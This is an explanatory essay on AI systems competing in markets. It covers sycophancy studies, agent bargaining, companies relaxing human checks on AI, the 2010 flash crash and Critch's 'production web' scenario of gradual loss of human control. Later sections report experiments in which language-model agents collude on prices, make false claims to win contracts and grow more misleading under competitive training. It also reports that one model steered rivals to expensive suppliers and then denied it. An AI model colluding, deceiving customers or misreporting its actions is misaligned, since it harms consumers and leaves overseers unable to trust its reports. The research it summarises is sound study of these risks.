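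In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested changes in both directions. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different sets of instructions and measured how often its answers were still accurate after a user repeatedly pushed back. About 400 people then either discussed politics with one version or got its feedback on emails they had written.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
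|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other versions |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | More trustworthy than the accurate version |
| Told to agree, even against the facts | 8.7% | No better than the version without instructions |

These results are compatible if users want about as much flattery as ordinary models already give them. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant was told not to take the user's side, so it was probably less flattering than the chatbots people are used to. Competition for users would then do little to make models more sycophantic, but a developer that made its models less sycophantic would be at a disadvantage. All 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, and this imbalance has shown no clear upward trend since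 2024.

The appeal a model loses by being candid may be small compared with other reasons to choose it. In the same experiment, people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o, nearly four times the effect of the extra flattery. A developer with a clearly better model can probably let it disagree with people and still attract users. The ordinary chatbot's moderate flattery also didn't ruin its advice. After talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions, and people answered questions with a correct answer more accurately.

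### When one side has the better agent

People can also use AI agents to bargain for them. The agents choose every offer, but the people they represent gain or lose the money.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes. Compared with deals in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, sellers with a weaker agent took in 7% to 14% less revenue. Their profits could fall by a much larger percentage, because a seller still has to pay for the goods. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, which is $4,000 to $8,000 on a $400,000 home. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to prices above its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases.

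These models are old now, and no real person stood to lose anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real goods. In December 2025, Claude agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend and could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of the others, each person's agent was equally likely to be Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

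People with Opus as their agent completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one version and Opus in another, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people could compare their results, but in an ordinary market, someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 never learns that another agent would have got $65.

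The stakes were small and the participants were volunteers from a company that sells the better agent, so the exact amounts may not carry over to other markets. Stronger models don't always win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When two models came from the same company, the stronger one generally got the larger share of the gains. This pattern didn't hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models of the other two.

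The agents' instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be, and this explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gains, counting only variation that the design could explain. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The results may differ because Anthropic's employees mostly changed their agents' manner, while Liang and Xu changed how much an agent would lose from a delay. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for their own agents than when they bargained directly. So agents may not make bargaining more equal even if everyone has the same model, because some people will write better instructions.

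Paying for a better agent is partly a positional contest. If the buyer and the seller both upgrade, neither gains an edge over the other, just as the ten applicants gained none once they all had the same tool. But bargaining also affects how much there is to share. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the best models secured 98.9% of the possible joint gains, before counting the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best models never did. So a buyer and seller who both upgrade may both be better off, as long as the better agents don't cost more than the gains they add.

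People who can't afford a more capable agent are at a disadvantage. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second wouldn't help a shopper who wants to buy from a large retailer with a much better agent. But it is unclear whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequalities. Online platforms have a great deal of power over their users, and a capable personal agent could reduce that power.

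## How does a contest between people become a contest between AI systems?

The Claude agents that traded folding bikes chose every offer, but people had decided to use them, and the market closed after a week. If many owners decide to use AI agents permanently, those agents can end up competing with each other constantly. Hendrycks describes how this might happen through steps that each look sensible to the company taking them. He presents the story as speculative, and each step depends on a condition that may not hold.

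### Why a company might stop checking

A freight broker finds trucks for other companies' goods. Customers ask several brokers for a price and often accept the first reasonable one. A broker whose clerk used to write the quotes might now have an AI system write them and the clerk check them. This change makes sense only if the AI is still cheaper after counting the cost of the AI's mistakes. It may never happen where errors are very expensive, or where customers will pay extra to deal with a person.

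Checking is now the slow part of the job. Suppose that checking a quote takes $2 of the clerk's time, the AI makes a serious error in one quote out of 100, the clerk catches 80% of these errors, and each uncaught error costs the broker $500. Checking then saves the broker an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4 per quote, which is more than the $2 it costs.

But customers don't like to wait. If only one of two brokers checks its quotes, suppose the faster one gains business worth $3 per quote and the slower one loses the same amount. Compared with a market in which both check, the broker's profit per quote changes as follows:

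| | Rival checks | Rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker checks** | $0 | −$3 |
| **Broker doesn't check** | +$1 | −$2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both brokers drop the check and lose $2 per quote.

The dilemma arises only if speed wins customers and customers can't tell which broker checks. Courts could also prevent it by making brokers pay more than $625 for each error. The check would then save more than $5, enough to cover both the clerk's time and the lost business. But if customers bore $400 of each $500 error, the check would save the broker only 80 cents, and the broker would drop it even without a rival. The check also saves less as the AI improves. With one error in 1,000 quotes, it saves 40 cents, and dropping it may be the right decision for everyone.

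Owners may also give an AI broader instructions after it has worked for a long time without mistakes. In Hendrycks's example, a company's AI has spent a year producing successful advertisements from detailed descriptions, so the company just asks it for a new campaign based on past successes. Later the company gives the AI access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire.

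This is reasonable only if success at narrow tasks predicts success at broad ones. Even for the narrow task, a clean record can mislead. A system that makes an error in 0.3% of quotes has about a 5% chance of writing 1,000 quotes in a row without an error. A clean record on quotes is hardly any evidence about how the system would manage a bank account.

A company can limit the damage by restricting an agent to a short list of systems, data and actions, and enforcing that list from outside the agent. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio said this often doesn't happen because it is hard to decide in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do. He said companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

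The broker's system will deal mainly with other AI systems if customers start sending agents to ask for quotes and trucking companies start using agents to answer, even if the broker makes no further decisions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect such interactions to become common, partly because agents that adapt on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a person. Customers can slow this down by insisting on a human contact, and a market can require agents to stop when prices move unusually fast.

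### How much have organizations handed over?

Some of the best evidence comes from records of how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. This fits the idea that owners check less as they gain trust, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving every action to watching for problems.

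Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve many steps one by one. Claude made these classifications from data that didn't show whether a person reviewed the results later.

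People still make most of the larger decisions, at least in programming. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

Surveys of managers suggest that delegation to AI is growing, but their results differ widely on how far it has gone. Help Net Security's October article reported that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they let AI do things that would have needed human approval a year earlier. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reported that 41% of organizations let agents make or approve important business decisions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. But a November study by PYMNTS found that 78% of large American companies would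 limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval.

Differences in the surveys' questions explain some of the gap. An agent that approves one kind of refund may count as making decisions in one survey but not in another. Several of the firms behind these surveys also sell AI services or security products, so they benefit if managers worry about falling behind or losing control.

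There is some direct evidence that competition puts pressure on companies' checks on AI. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 87% of 3,600 decision-makers said AI projects needed faster approval for their company to stay competitive. Of those, 91% also said their company needed to approve and monitor AI more effectively. Managers don't seem to be simply giving in to the pressure, since 45% ranked strong governance and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

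According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 77% of about 380 security and technology professionals said their AI agents already chained actions across other agents and tools in sequences that no single team had designed. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly.

### Tool, delegate or competitor?

An AI system can take part in a contest in three ways, and a simple test helps to identify each:

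- **Tool.** A person directs the system move by move. *Test:* if the person left for an hour, would the system make no further moves?
- **Delegate.** The system chooses moves for its owner, who takes the gains and losses. *Test:* do its moves take effect before a person has approved them?
- **Competitor.** The system's own persistence or resources depend on the result. *Test:* does winning leave it with more money, computing power, use or copies than losing would?

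A competitor doesn't need to want anything. A simple computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, counts as one because it runs on more computers when it gets past their defenses. The online shops' pricing programs are both delegates and competitors, since owners replace the ones that lose money. This is a weak form of competition between AI systems, because an owner can consider how a program made its money before deciding whether to keep it.

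| Contest | Who chooses the moves? | When does the system itself gain from winning? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | A program, within limits its firm sets | When the firm moves capital to the programs that earn most |
| Advertising auctions | Bidding software | When successful software gets a larger budget |
| Cyberattack | A person, or an agent that picks its own targets | When it can run copies of itself on captured computers |
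| Cyber defense | Software that blocks suspicious activity, often with human review | When customers renew it and drop a rival product |
| A company run by agents | The agents | When they can spend its profits on keeping themselves running |

In an advertising auction, a company might set its software to pay up to $20 for each new customer. If the software estimates that a visitor to a web page has a 1% chance of becoming a customer, it bids up to 20 cents. The auction ends before the page loads, so a person can approve the budget and the $20 limit but not each bid. The software is clearly a delegate, but whether it is also a competitor depends on what happens to its budget afterwards.

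A successful attack can directly give the attacking program more computers to run on, whereas a successful defense only lets the defending program keep the ones it has. The defending program's makers benefit only if customers notice that nothing went wrong and buy more of the program.

When agents run a company, who controls its money matters more than how many people it employs. If a human owner receives the profits and decides each month how much computing power to buy, the agents are working for the owner, with broad responsibilities. If the agents can spend the company's earnings on computing power themselves, those earnings can pay to keep them running without any person deciding that they should.

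### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

AI systems can cause trouble by reacting to each other even if they aren't competitors. On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling amid bad news about European debt when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators responsible for futures and shares, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

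At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company left the sale to a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in a similar earlier sale, made partly by hand.

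High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade extremely fast, probably bought the first contracts. These programs don't normally hold more than a few thousand at a time, so they soon began to sell them, often to each other. This increased the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

For example, if 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the 9% rule meant selling about 900 in the next. If the other programs then traded contracts among themselves until the volume reached 30,000, the rule meant selling 2,700, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them.

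In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by 1.7% over about the same period. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover.

A second crisis hit individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price change, so that people could look for errors. Some firms then withdrew from the market altogether. Orders to buy or sell "at the market" were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

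Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses left the market short of buyers when it needed them. The five-second stop probably worked better because it applied to everyone trading E-Minis at once. A single freight broker can also protect itself by switching off its agent, but it can't calm the market if all the others keep theirs running.

*Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the regulators' summary, quotes a New York Times account in which officials identified the fund that was selling as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but people at Waddell & Reed chose the settings that made it ignore price. This explanation of the crash is incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of using software to place and quickly cancel large sell orders, which may have helped to start the fall.

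The high-frequency programs traded much as they had on the three previous days. Rules that worked on ordinary days made the fall worse when investors were nervous and other programs reacted to the resulting trades. Modern AI agents can reason about the situation in ways these programs could not, so they might notice that something was wrong. They can also take many kinds of action besides buying and selling.

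### What can go wrong when AI systems meet?

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI systems into three kinds by what the systems are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when two agents of one trucking company send trucks to collect the same load. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when the agents of two brokers undercut each other until both brokers lose money. In collusion, agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete, as when the brokers' agents keep prices high together.

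They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely:

- **Information asymmetries:** agents know different things, which can lead to deception or prevent a deal that would help both.
- **Network effects:** a small change in some agents, or in how they are connected, can greatly change the behavior of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or people's choices about which agents to use, can favor undesirable behavior.
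- **Destabilizing dynamics:** agents that adapt to each other can create feedback loops, as in the flash crash.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents that can't make believable promises miss out on deals.
- **Emergent agency:** a group of harmless systems can develop abilities or goals that none of them has alone.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents give attackers new targets and new methods.

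This matters for safety testing because developers mostly test their systems one at a time. Two agents may each do exactly what their owners want and still end up in a damaging conflict, because the owners want different things. Testing either agent alone would miss the problem. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, so their list is mostly a guide to what researchers should look for and doesn't rank the dangers by likelihood.

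### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines how far delegation could go. His story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other because they make deals faster.

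The companies form what Critch calls a production web, in which they can supply each other with everything they need. They replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous payments, and sell excellent goods at very low prices. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. Courts see no harm because customers are getting a bargain. By the time people realize that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

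Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them after seeing their neighbors' economies boom. The ending stays the same because every version includes competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that making each AI system safe is valuable but may not be enough, and that people should also reduce the competitive pressure.

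Critics have objected that the story requires AI systems to fail their own owners. An honest AI adviser would warn the board, and governments too, that the company was helping to destroy the water supply. Governments regulate companies over far smaller dangers, and only a few governments would have to agree, because a few countries host most of the leading AI and chip companies. Critch would reply that each system can serve its own company well while all of them together produce a result that nobody wants. Honest advice doesn't change the companies' incentives in a prisoner's dilemma like this, but it does give governments a reason to change them.

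Another objection is that looking after people may cost too little to matter. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one spends an extra 4% on human welfare and reinvests 95%. All earn the same return. When the others have grown 10,000-fold, the generous company has grown 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900-fold, so its size relative to the others has fallen by only about 31%.

The answer changes if human involvement slows the company down. If waiting for people to approve deals halves its growth rate, it grows 100-fold while the others grow 10,000-fold, so its size relative to theirs falls by 99%. The story is therefore much more plausible if people are a bottleneck in every transaction than if they are an expense that a rich company can easily afford.

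Real economies also change more slowly than the one Critch describes. Large companies can remain inefficient for decades, customers can refuse to deal with machines, and a company that automates badly can lose to one that keeps its staff. These delays wouldn't necessarily prevent a production web, but they would give governments more time to notice it and act.

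## What do AI systems do when they compete in markets?

Critch's production web is a story, but researchers have run experiments that put AI systems in charge of small simulated companies. Most of these experiments test whether the systems undercut each other, as rival sellers should, or keep prices high together. Others test whether a system stays honest when it has to win customers.

### Two cherry stalls

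Suppose two stalls sell identical cherries, which cost them $1 a kilo. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 13 − p kilos an hour in total. Economists have two standard models of such a market. In Bertrand competition, each stall sets a price and customers go to the cheaper one. In Cournot competition, each stall decides how much to bring, and the price is whatever sells it all.

When the stalls set prices, one that charges $7 loses every customer to one that charges $6.99. Each keeps undercutting the other until the price reaches the cost of $1 and neither makes a profit. Competition is weaker when the stalls choose quantities instead. If one stall brings 4 kilos and the other brings q, the price is 9 − q dollars and the second stall makes a profit of (8 − q)q dollars, which is highest at q = 4. So each brings 4 kilos, and the price is $5. A single owner of both stalls would earn the most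 by selling 6 kilos in total at $7.

| Outcome | Price per kilo | Kilos sold | Hourly profit per stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive outcome, and Nash equilibrium when stalls set prices | $1 | 12 | $0 |
| Nash equilibrium when stalls choose quantities | $5 | 8 | $16 |
| Monopoly | $7 | 6 | $18 |

Two separate owners could also reach the monopoly outcome by bringing 3 kilos each. Either could then cheat by bringing 4.5 kilos, which lowers the price to $5.50 and earns the cheater $20.25 for an hour. But if the other owner responds by permanently going back to 4 kilos, the cheater can then earn only $16 an hour. Cheating gains $2.25 once and loses $2 in every later hour, so it doesn't pay if the owners expect to meet many more times.

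The owners never have to discuss this. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Customers pay as much as they would to a secret cartel, but tacit collusion is harder to prosecute because competition law mainly targets agreements. Researchers running experiments usually take the Nash equilibrium of a single round as the competitive level, which here is $1 or $5, depending on what the stalls choose.

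### From learning programs to language models

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, tracks the profit that follows each one, and increasingly picks the most profitable. As *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, such programs can arrive at prices above the competitive level without communicating. Later work found that this depends on details such as how much the programs experiment and whether both sellers use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, had language models set prices, and the models also kept prices above the Nash level.

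AI systems can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which companies run by language models sold several products, and each company specialized in some of them, although the companies couldn't send each other messages.

### Seeing the rival's prices

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market much like the cherry stalls. Put in cents, each unit costs a seller 10 cents, and no buyer pays more than 36 cents. The seller with the lowest price gets all the demand for 1,000 units, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split it. Sellers set prices in steps of 1.3 cents, so with two sellers any shared price from 10 to 12.6 cents is a Nash equilibrium.

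They first paired seven ordinary learning algorithms in every combination and let each pair compete for 10 million rounds. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended in the competitive range, so learning from experience doesn't automatically lead to high prices in this market.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash then ran both sellers in one of two setups. In the first, each agent saw both sellers' past prices and set a new price every round. In the second, each agent saw only a summary of what it had earned at each of its own prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned probabilities to the possible prices, and a program used those probabilities to draw its prices.

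With the first setup, the model came close to acting as a monopolist, and customers kept only 15% of the gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 32 cents. With the second, the same model was an almost perfect competitor. Customers kept 95% of the gains, and the average price was about 11 cents.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed the setup one part at a time in a second market, where the products differ and a seller with a slightly higher price keeps some customers. They measured the price on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. Having the agent output probabilities left the price near 1, while hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved it. The complete second setup lowered it to 0.13. Each version ran only five times, and the results varied widely for the two changes to the agent's information.

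In the cherry market, a stall can keep the price high only if it notices when the other stall cuts its price, which would explain why information matters so much. The agents' written notes fit this explanation. Agents made remarks about the rival, such as wanting to avoid a price war, in 94% of the notes from the first setup and 34% of those from the 25-round version of the second. Some agents rejected a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to cut its price too. But models' explanations of their choices can be incomplete or wrong, so the price changes are better evidence than the notes.

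### When different kinds of agent meet

Real sellers are unlikely to all use the same setup, so Bichler and colleagues had an agent with the full price record compete against one that worked from summaries and issued new probabilities every round. When each could see the other's prices, the full-record agent charged 36 cents in each of the last 100 rounds. The summary agent charged the same price in two thirds of those rounds and one step less in the rest.

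When the two agents charged the same price, they split a profit of $260 a round evenly. When the summary agent undercut the full-record agent, it earned $247 and its rival earned nothing. In a typical three rounds, they matched prices twice and the summary agent undercut once, so it made $507 and the full-record agent made $260. That gave the summary agent about 66% of the profit. The full-record agent tolerated this, perhaps because a price war would have left it with even less. Customers paid almost the monopoly price throughout.

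When the summary agent couldn't see its rival's price, the market price rose and fell in cycles and averaged about 26 cents. The full-record agent kept returning to a high price, and the summary agent followed with a price just under it and took 71% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

Adding sellers sometimes restored competition. In markets with three sellers that included both kinds of agent, prices ended at 11 to 12 cents. When all the sellers were full-record agents, the price ended at 26 cents with three sellers and 36 cents with four. Each of these markets ran once, so the results are only examples of what can happen, and the difference between three and four sellers may be chance.

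Sellers could have good reason to use such agents even if nobody colludes. Against four ordinary learning algorithms, the agent that updated every 25 rounds earned 71% to 72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were slow to adjust. Algorithms that made full use of the rival's prices did better against the agents. One earned 71% of the profit against a full-record agent by pricing a step or two below the agent's high price.

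### Producing less than competition would

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4 decide how much a firm would produce and how much it would invest in lowering its costs. In nine games of 300 rounds between two GPT-4 firms, average prices near the end ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the Nash equilibrium price. Some firms produced only half as much as they would in the Nash equilibrium.

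To test whether prices were high because GPT-4 was bad at the game, the researchers also matched it with a program that always produced the Nash quantity and one that always chose its best response to the previous round. GPT-4 settled on the Nash quantity against both programs in all three games. It also invested close to the best amount when it played against itself, so it wasn't making random mistakes.

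Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that GPT-4 deliberately held back production. Their tests show that it could find a good answer against a predictable rival. Competing against another copy of GPT-4 is harder, because each copy keeps changing the market that the other is trying to learn about. That difficulty could still explain some of the reduced production.

In games with five firms, whose starting market shares ranged from 5% to 35%, prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The smallest firm produced more than its Nash quantity, and in some games earned more than twice its Nash profit, because the larger firms were keeping the price high. When best-response programs replaced GPT-4 at the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the Nash level. These results come from three games of each kind, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

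### Traders who wait for one more cent

Stock exchanges use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade happens when an offer to buy meets an offer to sell. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that human traders in such a market soon approach the competitive price, even though each knows only the most they will pay or the least they will accept.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated his experiment with language models. Eleven buyers had private limits from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had the same range of minimum prices. The competitive result is six trades at $2, which together create $7.50 of gains. Each model filled all 22 roles in ten separate markets of five rounds. These are the averages for the last round:

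| Traders | Average price | Spread of prices around $2 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith's experiment) | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

The agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 almost never accepted a deal until the gap between the best offers had nearly closed, so many rounds ended before its traders had agreed on anything. In the fourth round, they achieved only 36% of the possible gains. Waiting reduced the gains because each round was limited to 300 turns. Longer rounds might have helped, but a market works less well if traders need much longer to settle on a price.

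High prices in the other experiments may therefore not be evidence of collusion. A price above the competitive level suggests collusion only if the agents would otherwise have priced competitively, and in this market they often didn't. Deshpande and Jacobson's games against predictable rivals and Bichler and colleagues' switches between setups are more informative than a high price alone.

### Why visible prices can push pay down

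The results also differ because agents have more chance to retaliate in some markets than in others. When two sellers meet hundreds of times, each knows if the other cut the price and can retaliate later. In Struski and colleagues' market, each trader faced 21 others for only five rounds, and each could trade only once per round, so punishing a particular trader would have been difficult.

A simulated job market produced the opposite of Bichler and colleagues' result on visible prices. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026), agents either bid for small jobs or trained each round, and clients chose among the bidders by price and reputation. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, winning bids late in the game fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget. An agent that holds out for a higher price in such a market probably loses the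 job to one of many others, though neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

Agents also generally trained less when they could see the winning bids, though this effect was less consistent than the fall in prices. A market can therefore be very competitive on price and still give agents little reason to improve. When clients paid for the quality they received instead of a fixed fee, the clients' average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the experiment's scale.

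AI workers can also do several jobs at once, which favors whichever agent has the best reputation. In a version with 100 agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could specialize in different jobs.

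Different instructions probably also contribute, but they can't explain all of the results. Bichler and colleagues gave the same profit-focused prompt to the full-record agents, which kept prices high, and to the agents that updated every 50 rounds, which drove prices down.

### Winning over an audience

A seller can also win customers by overstating its product's quality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win would make it less truthful. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for candidates and posting about news.

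For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner. In the version shown below, they also trained it to predict what the audience would say about the messages. GPT-4o checked the results for misrepresentation or disinformation.

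| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Campaign messages also became more populist.

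But the changes are often small. Training added about one misleading pitch in every 300 of Llama's sales pitches. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, so the training doesn't always make a model less honest. And since El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself and not from competition.

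A test with real people makes the gains more believable. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product description 56.2% of the time, almost as often as the simulated customers did. A company could therefore train a model on a simulated audience and expect it to sell more to a real one.

### Bidders who exaggerate

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and a separate auditor, who could check it against the truth. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, with no training of the underlying model. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 50 scenarios.

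The models had no permission to deceive, but they made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before they revised their instructions and in 90–98% afterwards. The share of an agent's turns that contained a false claim rose from 36–64% to 48–78%, depending on the model. Win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

Lying more often doesn't seem to explain why the agents won. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, while its average number of false claims per session rose only from 3.62 to 3.74, so it must have become more persuasive in some other way, perhaps by choosing better lies or by describing its real strengths better. Agents that Ying and colleagues told to improve honestly could also win. Gemini won every contest under that instruction, though it still made some false claims. In nine new scenarios, strategies based on deception worked more reliably than those based on honesty.

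The client in this experiment couldn't check bidders' claims and never met a bidder again, so the conditions were ideal for lying. The agents also revised their instructions only once. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that this is adaptation by a single agent, not selection among many.

*EAIR* (2026) found a weaker effect in a different setting. Three agents rated their own ability to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year, and a coordinating agent picked one using only those ratings. After one round of competitive bidding, the ratings became more assertive in 12 of 30 trials, but there was no sign that the coordinator chose the wrong reviewer more often. The agent that exaggerated its ratings most was not the one with an incentive to win, so some overconfidence can occur without competition.

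The rules of a market can give AI agents a reason to be honest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language model agents in systems that use ranked preferences to assign applicants to places, such as pupils to schools. Under the Boston mechanism, an applicant can gain by not ranking a very popular favorite first, and the agents often misreported their preferences. Rules that make an honest ranking the best strategy in every case worked even better with language models than with people. If agents are quick to find profitable lies, they may also be quick to recognize when lying gains them nothing.

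### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on running businesses, has built a test that combines pricing, bargaining and messages between rivals. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored on how much money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

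In a round reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 openly coordinated prices with its competitors, and bottled water went up to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Because these agents made actual proposals to each other, this was ordinary price-fixing rather than tacit collusion. A human seller could go to prison for it in some countries.

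In the September 24 round, by contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion in four games among the three models. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
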